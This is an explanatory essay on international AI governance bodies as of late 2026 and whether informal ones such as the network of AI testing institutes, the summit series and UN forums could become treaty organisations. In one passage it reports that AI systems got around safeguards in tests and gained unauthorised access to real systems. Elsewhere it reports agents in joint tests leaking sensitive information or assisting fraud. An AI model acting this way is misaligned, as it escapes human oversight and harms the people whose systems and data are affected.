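# Whether an informal intergovernmental AI body can become a formal one, and under what conditions

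## What makes an international body informal or formal

Governments cooperate through two broad kinds of international body. States create a treaty organisation, such as the United Nations, NATO or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through a binding agreement and give it a permanent staff. An informal body, such as the G7 or the G20, has no founding treaty and is a group of governments that meets repeatedly on the basis of shared, non-binding understandings.

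Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through informal bodies, namely summits, intergovernmental dialogues and a network of state institutes that test AI models. Whether one of these could become a formal organisation, with a treaty, staff and legal powers, depends partly on what counts as formal, which scholars and lawyers define in different ways.

### Vabulas and Snidal's definition

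*Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of at least three states. Its members share explicit expectations but have no formal treaty. They hold recurrent meetings but have no secretariat, meaning permanent staff who work for the body and not for one member government. The earliest case they identify is the Concert of Europe, which dates from 1815, the same year as the first treaty organisation, the Rhine Commission.

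The Missile Technology Control Regime fits all three conditions. Its 35 members meet regularly and apply a common export policy to a detailed list of missile equipment and technology, but the arrangement does not legally bind them.

"High-level" refers more to authority than to title. Ministers, ambassadors and heads of government qualify because they can make political commitments for their states. Central bank governors also qualify, but officials who supervise commercial banks do not. Informal bodies have no legal text behind their members' promises, so those promises depend solely on the authority of the people who make them.

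The shared expectations can take almost any written form, from a press release to a charter, as long as no treaty established the group. They must also concern an open-ended purpose. Vabulas and Snidal exclude the nineteenth-century monetary conferences because states called them to negotiate one set of arrangements.

The strictest rule is that an informal body cannot have a secretariat. The Regional Cooperation Council in south-eastern Europe does not qualify because it has a secretariat in Sarajevo, and the Indian Ocean Rim Association does not qualify because it has a permanent secretary general who assigns work and manages a budget. An informal body can have a rotating chair that organises a year of meetings, as the G20 does. It can also have a small, temporary support office that only assists the members.

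Vabulas and Snidal take their definition of a formal organisation from the Correlates of War project, whose data many researchers use to count international organisations. Under this definition, a formal organisation has at least three member states, a treaty, and a secretariat or similar permanent structure. The minimum of three is a convention, which the project's *IGO codebook v2.1* adopted because most of the literature already used it. A state joins a treaty organisation by ratifying the treaty, whereas it belongs to an informal body by attending and taking part.

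### Mixed cases

Few bodies match either definition perfectly. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, an early draft by Vabulas and Snidal (2011), places both types on a longer scale. It starts with no organisation and rises through tacit norms, single agreements such as the Plaza communiqué on exchange rates, and conference series such as the Earth Summit. Informal bodies come next. Above them are treaties with little organisation attached, working groups inside existing organisations, treaty organisations, and at the top the European Union, which makes and enforces rules centrally. The order is rough, because a body can be formal in one respect and informal in another.

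The Asia-Pacific Group, a regional body against money laundering, has a secretariat but no treaty. The Euro Group, in which the finance ministers of the euro countries meet, has had a basis in the EU treaties since 2009 but has no secretariat of its own. The treaty protocol that provides for its meetings describes them as informal.

Classifying such cases takes judgement. Vabulas and Snidal publish a list of more than 230 borderline bodies, and they have changed how they classify some bodies. Their 2011 draft listed the Euro Group as informal, but their 2020 paper treats it as mixed. The draft also included the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators, even though the committee already had a permanent secretariat.

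### A simpler test, and what it changes

Roger and Rowan (2020), in *Analyzing International Organizations*, classify a body as formal or informal solely by whether its founding instrument is legally binding. Having a secretariat does not affect the classification, and they set no minimum rank for attendees. They argue that lawyers and governments already think of international organisations in this broad way. Canada's statute on the subject, for instance, covers an organisation "whether or not established by treaty".

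The two tests can classify the same body differently. Suppose a group of ministers that has only issued communiqués hires a director and twenty staff and rents an office. It would no longer be a purely informal body under Vabulas and Snidal's rules, but it would be as informal as before under Roger and Rowan's, because its founding documents would still not be binding. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is close to this case, with a secretariat in Singapore and no founding treaty.

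Roger and Rowan's criterion is poorly suited to studying change because it classifies bodies by their founding, which never changes. They count the Nordic Council among the informal bodies that the Correlates of War data wrongly record as formal. But the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011) cite it as a body that began without a treaty and later acquired one. One has to look at the instrument in force today to see that kind of formalisation. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), also on Roger and Rowan's list, is even harder to classify because the 1947 agreement bound its parties on tariffs but set up no organisation.

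For AI, the rule about rank matters most. Vabulas and Snidal exclude networks of lower-level officials who handle technical and administrative questions and cannot make broad political commitments. They note in their codebook that the word "network" in a title is often a sign of such a group. In November 2024 governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are technical institutes, so it falls outside Vabulas and Snidal's strict definition, but Roger and Rowan's criterion would not exclude it on grounds of rank. Vabulas and Snidal's figures on how often informal bodies formalise therefore describe groups of leaders and ministers, and apply to a network of testing institutes only by analogy.

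### The steps of formalisation

Formalisation usually happens in steps, though both tests treat it as a single change. An informal body becomes more formal when it gains any of seven things: a written mandate, fixed membership rules, a secretariat, an assured budget, legal personality, a binding treaty, or the power to verify compliance or impose sanctions. It can gain them years apart, in varying order, and stop at any point.

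A written mandate sets out what the group is for. It doesn't need legal force, so a memorandum of understanding is enough, and Vabulas and Snidal note that one is easier to negotiate and adapt than a treaty. The mandate provides continuity, because a new chair or a newly elected government inherits an agenda and does not have to argue for one from scratch.

Membership rules determine who has a say. In many informal bodies, the participants change from one meeting to the next. Under the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, an applicant negotiates terms with the organisation, and the members approve them by a two-thirds majority (a United Nations handbook on treaty clauses reproduces the procedure). A minority can therefore be outvoted. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, call this pooling, in which states move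 decisions into a collective body and put their national vetoes at risk. They distinguish it from delegation, in which member governments transfer a task or decision to the body or its staff.

When states delegate work to an international body, they usually do so through a secretariat. It keeps records, drafts papers, continues shared work between meetings, and stays in place when the chair rotates. Even a formal body can have a very small secretariat. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, a treaty organisation, had nine full-time staff when Vabulas and Snidal looked in 2011.

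Some informal bodies get administrative help from a host, an existing treaty organisation that lends them staff, premises or legal personality. The International Organization for Migration does this for the Global Forum on Migration and Development, whose support unit is in Geneva. Such a unit can book rooms and circulate documents, but neither it nor its host has authority to run the forum.

Staff need funding that does not depend on each year's voluntary contributions. With an assured budget, a body can sign multi-year contracts and plan work that will continue even if one government loses interest. Treaties can make contributions obligatory and sometimes specify the amounts. According to the United Nations handbook, the Food Aid Convention of 1999 listed each member's commitment in tonnes of wheat or its equivalent, from 30,000 for Norway to 2.5 million for the United States.

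Legal personality is a body's capacity to sign contracts, employ people, own property and make agreements in its own name. A body without it needs a member government or a host organisation to sign on its behalf. For example, an informal group of AI institutes that wanted joint access to a company's unreleased model could not itself be a party to the contract.

International legal personality also allows a body to pursue others for breaches of international law and means it can be responsible for its own. The International Court of Justice held, in an opinion that the International Law Commission cites, that the United Nations can bring international claims. The court has also said that international organisations must meet their obligations under general international law, a statement that the international law scholar Daugirdas examines in detail.

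International bodies normally get legal personality from a treaty, but they can also get it in other ways. The International Law Commission defines an international organisation as an organisation that is established by "a treaty or other instrument governed by international law" and has its own international legal personality. The commission had in mind other instruments such as a resolution adopted by a conference of states. In principle, then, a body could acquire legal personality before it has a treaty, or without ever having one.

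A binding treaty creates legal obligations between members, so a government that ignores it breaks international law, whereas ignoring a communiqué only disappoints its partners. A treaty can also settle the body's mandate, membership, staff, funding and legal personality in a single text, which is why people often speak of formalisation as if it were one event.

The power to verify that members follow the rules, or to sanction those that don't, reaches furthest into what states do at home. Agreements give IAEA inspectors the right to visit nuclear sites. In the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal group that tries to stop shipments of materials for weapons of mass destruction, each government decides case by case whether to join an exercise. A treaty does not guarantee this power, and a few informal bodies have gained considerable leverage over states without a treaty.

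### How a treaty comes into force

Creating a treaty organisation takes more than a successful negotiation. Once the negotiators agree on a text, they adopt it. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, describes adoption as the formal act that establishes the treaty's form and content, but adoption does not make the treaty binding on anyone.

Signing comes next, but it does not make a state a party where the treaty requires ratification, as modern multilateral treaties generally do. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the treaty-making process and creates a good-faith duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join, as the United States and Israel did in notices about the International Criminal Court.

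Ratification is the international act by which a state that has signed a treaty consents to be bound by it. The government deposits a formal document with the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. Approval at home is a separate, earlier step. According to the United Nations handbook, the gap between signature and ratification gives governments time to win that approval and to pass any laws the treaty requires. Treaties also stall during this gap, since the legislators who must approve a text are often not the people who negotiated it. A state that missed the signing period can usually accede instead, a single act with the same legal effect as ratification.

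The treaty still has no force until it meets its own threshold. Under the usual formula, given in the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a treaty enters into force a set period after a fixed number of states have ratified or acceded to it, and then only for the states that consented. Negotiators bargain over that number. A low threshold lets an organisation start quickly with whichever states are willing. A high threshold, or one that names particular states, prevents the organisation from starting without them but lets a few holdouts block everyone else.

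The convention banning anti-personnel mines entered into force on 1 March 1999, less than eighteen months after negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997. It opened for signature in Ottawa in December 1997 and needed forty ratifications to enter into force. It did so without the United States, Russia or China.

The rules for counting ratifications also affect when a treaty enters into force. Under the Stockholm Convention on toxic chemicals, a ratification by a regional organisation such as the European Union does not count towards the threshold in addition to those of its member states. Because a signed treaty can fail to reach its threshold, Vabulas and Snidal date an informal body's change of status from the year its treaty enters into force, not the year its members sign it.

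## The international AI bodies of 2026 and how formal each one is

In early December 2026, none of the main informal bodies on AI had a founding treaty, legal personality or a secretariat. Most had a written mandate, and a few had a stable membership. The United Nations (UN) had also set up a dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. Both could rely on UN staff but had no regulatory power. None of the bodies in the table below could inspect an AI company or penalise a government.

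| Body | Written mandate | Members | Secretariat | Budget | Legal personality | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Mission statement, 2024 | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | None; the UK coordinates | None of its own | None | None |
| AI summits | None for the series; a new declaration each time | Governments that the host invites | None; the host organises | The host pays | None | None |
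| G7 Hiroshima process | Voluntary code of conduct, 2023 | Seven countries and the EU | None; the presidency rotates | None of its own | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | UN resolution, for two sessions | All 193 UN members | UN staff | None of its own | Only the UN's | None of its own |
| UN Scientific Panel | UN resolution, for three years | 40 individual experts | UN staff | None of its own | Only the UN's | None of its own |
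| US-China dialogue | Announcement, September 2026 | Two governments | None announced | None announced | None | None |
| Paris declaration | Declaration, November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 AI executives by 23 November | None | None | None | None |

China's World AI Cooperation Organization is not in the table because it did not start as an informal body. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026).

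### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have a public institute that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States and the United Kingdom announced the first two in November 2023. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, a group of governments signed a statement of intent on cooperation between such institutes, and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo launched a network of them. The statement listed activities that cooperation "may include", such as sharing research and model tests, but set no specific goals or mechanisms, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

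The network also had no rule for choosing members. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement, and CSIS describes them as potential members at the launch. In September 2024, however, Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced that Kenya would take the last place for the time being. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The list was the same in July 2026.

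The institutes first met as a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair, and adopted a mission statement. In it, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes itself as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". It gives four priorities:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common practices for testing models
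- shared approaches to interpreting the tests
- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

The members "plan" to do these things and will share results "as appropriate". They did not set out how to admit new members, vote, hire staff or raise money. The heads of the institutes, not ministers, adopted the text.

The network's main practical work has been joint testing. Before the San Francisco meeting, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in which members tested a single foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the network's own account, calls the pilot a "proof-of-concept". A second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry's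 *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The third and largest exercise, later in 2025, covered AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. *International joint testing exercise*, a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes two strands. In one, led by Singapore, the institutes ran two models through about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The models did worse than in earlier conversational tests. Even in the best combinations of model and risk, they behaved safely in only about 60 to 70 per cent of tests, compared with about 99 per cent in an earlier exercise, although the two exercises used different models and topics. The institutes also tried using other AI models to grade the results, but these disagreed with human graders about a quarter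 of the time and were usually more lenient.

In the other strand, led by the United Kingdom, three institutes ran two open models on public cybersecurity tests, varying one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, for example, produced almost no extra successes. The institutes hid the models' names because they were studying testing methods, not rating products.

This work needed no central staff. France and Kenya contributed new tasks, six institutes translated the material and graded answers in their own languages, and others analysed the records of the cybersecurity tests. So the network can run a sizeable scientific project in its present form. It has not yet taken on a task that its members couldn't divide among themselves, such as holding confidential information from companies on behalf of all ten. The United States does not appear in the published lists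 of participants for the second and third exercises, which suggests that the work can go on without the network's most powerful member.

The members gave the group its present name, without the word "Safety", at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a press release of 9 December, explains that the name reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The United Kingdom became Network Coordinator at the same time.

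The new name suited US policy, though the press release doesn't mention American politics. Both the US and UK institutes had already dropped "Safety" from their names that year. The US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists the agency's aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence". The 2024 mission statement had referred to minimising harm. Because the network had no treaty, its members could change its name and emphasis at a single meeting, without parliamentary approval. That flexibility probably helped keep the United States in, but it also leaves the mandate vulnerable to a change of government in a leading member.

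The network has since moved from exercises to written guidance. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement on how to evaluate AI, including that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their methods repeatable and report uncertainty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists questions the members had not settled, such as how much evaluators should disclose when details of a test could help someone misuse a model.

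In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for third-party evaluators, which test models independently of the companies that build them. It covers how to choose tests, compare results and bring out a model's full abilities. The members plan further guidance on agents. This work resembles the early work of an international standards body, except that no evaluator or company has to follow the guidance.

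### The summit series

The AI summits involve far more governments than the network, and at a higher level. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists three original aims: to put the study of frontier AI risks on a firmer scientific footing, to give companies a place to present their safety plans, and to build cooperation across geopolitical divides. The first aim led to the International AI Safety Report, written by a panel of experts. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made voluntary promises called the Frontier Safety Commitments.

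Later hosts changed the focus of the summits. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* traces a shift from safety to "action" and then to the spread and development of AI, and describes the Indian event as more of a trade show than a policy conference.

Support for the summit declarations has varied too. China signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, as Hallam reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). A year later, both the United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations initially signed it. Three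 more countries joined within days.

The New Delhi text drew many signatures but contains no concrete commitments. The Indian government delayed its publication by a day to collect more signatures. The US signed even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, declared at the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who dismissed the text as "another round of generic voluntary promises". The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many governments would join a body with powers.

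The summit series has become more regular in that hosts now know their turn more than a year ahead and can prepare together. Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, observed in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the summits had changed from ad hoc gatherings into a recurring process, and noted recommendations to institutionalise them further.

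Each summit still gets its money mainly from the host government. The Swiss foreign ministry said that the existing budget would cover the 2027 summit, with contributions from third parties (FDFA, 2026). The government expects the summit to cost nearly six million Swiss francs and says sponsors must have no influence, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). It has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims for the event. But she works for the host, and nobody is employed to follow up promises from one summit to the next.

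### The G7 Hiroshima process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies in which the European Union also takes part, began its Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and later a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow it. CSIS noted that the code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems but lacks technical definitions of either word. Two companies could therefore both report compliance and mean different things.

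The process has fixed participants and a written text, so it is further along the list of steps than the summits. Its weak point is continuity, because the G7 has no permanent staff and each year's presidency sets the agenda. France held the presidency in 2026. Officials updated the reporting framework in May, around a meeting of digital ministers, but none of the texts from the leaders' meeting in Évian on 15 to 17 June mentioned the process, according to Tanner and colleagues. France had instead invited executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to a working lunch with the leaders. The framework continues, but without the backing of heads of government, which is the main advantage of an informal body of this rank.

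### The UN Dialogue and Scientific Panel

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all UN member states. The UN General Assembly established it in resolution A/RES/79/325, after governments had promised it in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

The Dialogue's great advantage is that all 193 UN members have a seat, compared with ten members in the network and eight participants in the G7 process. Secretary-General António Guterres has said that 111 of the countries at the first session had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also attended. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received in advance, governments put help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups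 put safety first.

The United States took part only at working level and sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The session produced no binding rules, and the Dialogue has no power to make any. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including everyone gives the process its legitimacy but also makes agreement on substance harder. The centre expects the next co-chairs to work towards "common understandings" on priorities, which would still be well short of rules.

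The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a different job, which is to give governments evidence and leave the policy decisions to them. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In its first report, the panel told governments that control methods are lagging behind AI agents. The co-chairs presented the report at the Geneva session and deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence.

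The Dialogue and the panel are hard to classify. The General Assembly of the UN, a treaty organisation, created both by formal resolution, which gives them a firmer legal origin than a summit communiqué would. They can also rely on UN officials for administrative support. Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 scale ranks working groups inside existing organisations above informal bodies for reasons like these. But neither has legal personality of its own, so both fall outside the International Law Commission's definition of an international organisation. The resolution also gave neither of them authority over states or companies.

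Their dependence on the UN also limits how long they last. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a July 2026 Brookings forum pointed out that the panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The Dialogue's second session coincides with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which gives governments an occasion to extend the Dialogue, change it or let it end. Unlike an informal group such as the G7, which can decide for itself to meet again, the Dialogue needs a new UN decision to continue.

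### The US-China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. The arrangement has only two members, fewer than Vabulas and Snidal's minimum of three states, and would still fall short if the two governments signed a treaty and hired staff.

The channel between the United States and China matters because, according to the UN panel's first report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 per cent. China does not belong to the network of AI institutes or the G7. Both countries attend the summits and the UN Dialogue, but those large meetings are poorly suited to handling an urgent incident between two rivals. The channel could become useful without becoming more formal, and a wider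 body would still have to persuade both governments to use it.

### The appeals and declarations of autumn 2026

On 21 September 2026, a group of 22 political leaders and ministers called for stronger oversight of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), refers to recent cases in which AI systems got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

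Their third request is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". Such a body could write standards, make it possible to check compliance, and call governments together whenever AI passed a set level of ability. "Explore" commits nobody to founding anything, and the wording leaves open whether governments should strengthen an existing body or start a new one. The proposed functions are ambitious. To know when a model had crossed a threshold, the institution would need access to test results that companies and governments now control.

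The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Half of the network's ten members had a leader on this first list. The list included no leader from the United States, China, France, Japan or the United Kingdom, although the appeal remained open to other leaders.

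Some of those absent from the first list joined a separate initiative seven weeks later. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a text in Paris. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government published it as a declaration. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. According to President Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

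The full text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains more practical detail than the September appeal. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers promise to have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

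The Paris text is weaker on institutions, though. It mentions the September appeal as part of the groundwork for cooperation but doesn't repeat the appeal's request for an international institution. The signatories see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", an idea they raise in connection with incident reporting. They recognise that the network of AI institutes can help make evaluations comparable, but they give it no staff or funds, and they don't decide who will run the repository. They also set no date to meet again, and without recurrent meetings they do not yet form an informal body under Vabulas and Snidal's definition.

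National authorities would handle enforcement, and the signatories commit to follow those authorities' safety standards. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power. Macron later suggested strengthening it by requiring companies to agree to the principles before they can sell in a market. Governments could impose this condition through their own laws without founding an international organisation.

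Guterres made that argument in a video message to an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted on 23 November. He called on UN member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models, with help for countries that cannot afford to implement them. He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

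Governments could meet the request for a framework with another voluntary document, which would not require a new organisation, or they could negotiate a treaty and assign a body to oversee it. Independent oversight would be difficult without permanent staff, but Guterres's published list does not specify who would do the work or whether the rules would be binding. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so most of the year he asked for will fall under his successor.

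## The view that informal bodies grow into formal ones

Supporters of gradual growth expect an informal body to gain rules, staff and eventually a treaty as its members come to trust each other and give it more to do. The leaders behind the September 2026 appeal asked governments only to "explore" an international institution. That would not worry these supporters, who think that governments rarely know at the start how much authority they are willing to give up, and that they find out by working together.

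### Abbott and Snidal's pathways

Abbott and Snidal (2009) give the general theory in *Pathways to international cooperation*. They argue that states usually build cooperation through intermediate steps, such as a non-binding declaration, a vague undertaking or an agreement among a few countries, though they accept that states sometimes go from little cooperation to a great deal in one "big bang".

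A government may not know how serious a problem is, what its partners can do, or how people at home and abroad will react. If it has to choose at once between a full treaty and nothing, this uncertainty may well lead it to choose nothing. An informal body lets it commit only as far as it is comfortable, and gives it a chance to learn enough to go further.

Abbott and Snidal describe three pathways, which Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise:

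- Governments adopt a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties, and make it more detailed over time.
- A few governments make an agreement, and others join later.
- Governments adopt soft law, meaning written commitments that are not legally binding, and later turn it into binding law.

The soft-law pathway fits today's AI bodies best, because the framework-convention pathway starts with a treaty. Governments can also combine pathways. The network of AI institutes, for example, could admit more members while its guidance became binding rules.

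A commitment can also harden only in part. Abbott and Snidal judge how "hard" a commitment is by whether it is binding, how precise it is, and whether it gives a third party authority to interpret or apply it. A binding treaty with vague duties is therefore still partly soft. But in an earlier article they wrote that states often prefer soft law for its own sake, and they do not think all of it will harden.

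### How the growth is supposed to happen

Repeated meetings give governments a record of each other's behaviour. If ten members promise to share test results by a deadline, each can later see who did. Shaffer and Pollack cite work by David Trubek and colleagues, who argue that peer review and the exchange of good practice build trust, and that voluntary standards can become binding once uncertainty has fallen and more governments agree. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen, in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, apply this idea to AI and describe soft law as a way for states to test commitments before formalising them.

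The record can also discourage members from formalising the network. The United States seems to have stayed out of the last two joint tests, which gives the other members some reason to doubt that it would honour a larger commitment. Keeping easy promises is also little evidence that a member would keep harder ones. An institute that translates test questions on time has not shown that its government would let foreign inspectors into a data centre.

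Shared technical work makes later obligations easier to write down. A treaty that told governments to "test dangerous models" would be almost impossible to enforce if they disagreed about what counts as a test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that if the institutes agreed on the steps for evaluating a particular risk, and each country put those steps into its own regulations, the result would be an international standard. The network's 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators is an early move toward such a standard. However, good methods do not give governments a reason to sign a treaty, and precise wording can make agreement harder by exposing their differences.

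People whose work depends on a body have a reason to argue for it. In *Discovering cooperation*, Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2022) expect international staff, national officials, politicians and private groups to press for change when an organisation's powers no longer match its work, although member governments still decide. An informal body has no staff of its own, so the pressure has to come from national institutes and from outside. Belfield expects some of it to come from AI companies, which would rather follow one agreed procedure than give the same information to several institutes.

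But people with a stake in a body may also want to keep it as it is. Lenz and colleagues note that many scholars expect institutions to become harder to change with age, because people invest in the existing arrangements. The head of a national institute who can settle matters directly with nine counterparts might see an independent secretary general as a rival.

New tasks require staff. Ten institutes can organise one joint test among themselves. If they also ran an incident database, certified evaluators and stored companies' confidential results, someone would have to do that work every day. Hooghe and Marks see delegation as a way to reduce the effort that cooperation takes, which is greater in larger organisations with broader responsibilities. They also point out that a body can have a strong secretariat while every member keeps its veto. This kind of growth is therefore easier for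 governments to agree to, because they can accept permanent staff without letting other countries outvote them.

Finally, a voluntary rule can become expected practice and then law. If states follow a practice consistently and come to believe that the law requires it, it can bind them as customary international law, without a treaty. National authorities can also adopt the rule. Shaffer and Pollack discuss research by Janet Koven Levit, who describes how informal rules start in a small group of practitioners and end up in official legal systems. Wallach and colleagues give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which had no binding force when the UN adopted it in 1948.

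In that example the rules became binding, but the body that wrote them had been a treaty organisation from the start. It is easy to confuse rules becoming binding with a body becoming formal. If all ten members of the network wrote its testing guidance into national law, companies would have to follow it, but the network would still have no staff and no treaty.

### When governments want different rules

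Shaffer and Pollack accept that soft law can lead to binding law, but they think this mostly happens when powerful states want roughly the same outcome. They criticise international lawyers for relying too much on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides gain if both keep a promise but each is tempted to cheat. Frequent meetings and mutual monitoring help in that situation, but many international disputes are about which rule to adopt.

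Suppose Country X and Country Y each have their own standard for testing AI models. If both use X's standard, X gains 3 points and Y gains 1. If both use Y's standard, Y gains 3 and X gains 1. If they use different standards, neither gains anything. Once they have agreed on a standard, neither has a reason to cheat, so better monitoring adds nothing. Agreeing is the hard part, because each wants the other to give way. A binding treaty makes this problem worse, because the country that gives way gets the smaller gain for longer.

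Shaffer and Pollack argue that when powerful states disagree, they may use soft law to weaken binding rules they dislike, or binding rules to weaken soft law. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food. Voluntary forums can then lose their usual advantages, because governments that fear the consequences of a text start to bargain over it as if it were a treaty. A forum can harden in this way without its members getting any closer to founding an organisation.

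### The evidence from regional organisations

Lenz and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence for growth from within. They begin with two trade organisations in the Americas from the early 1990s. Mercosur, in South America, started in 1991 and added dispute-settlement panels in 1993 and a secretariat in 1995. Its members gave the secretariat more responsibilities in 2003, created a permanent tribunal in 2004 and set up a parliament in 2007. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) was reformed once in about thirty years, and that reform barely changed its institutions.

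Their explanation is the founding contract. An open-ended contract commits members to a broad purpose without saying where cooperation should end. Mercosur's refers to an "ever closer union" between peoples. A closed contract sets a definite goal, such as NAFTA's free trade area of a specified scope. Under an open-ended contract, members can take up new subjects without renegotiating the organisation's mandate. As the subjects multiply, members need someone to organise the agenda, supply impartial information and settle disputes. They may also create a parliament or consultative body to make decisions more acceptable to the public.

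Lenz and colleagues tested this on 41 regional organisations between 1950 and 2019. They used treaties, protocols and rules of procedure to score how much authority each organisation's independent bodies had in each year, from 0, where governments keep full control, to 1, where independent bodies hold the authority. They also counted how many of 25 policy areas each organisation worked in.

At their founding, 25 organisations had open-ended contracts and 16 had closed ones. Over its lifetime, the average organisation with an open-ended contract added 8.1 policy areas and 0.21 points of delegation, compared with 3.1 policy areas and 0.07 points for those with closed contracts. For scale, average delegation in the 20 organisations with continuous data from 1975 to 2019 rose from 0.14 to 0.29, which Lenz and colleagues equate to adding a secretariat that alone sets the policy agenda and can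 also make proposals in two other areas.

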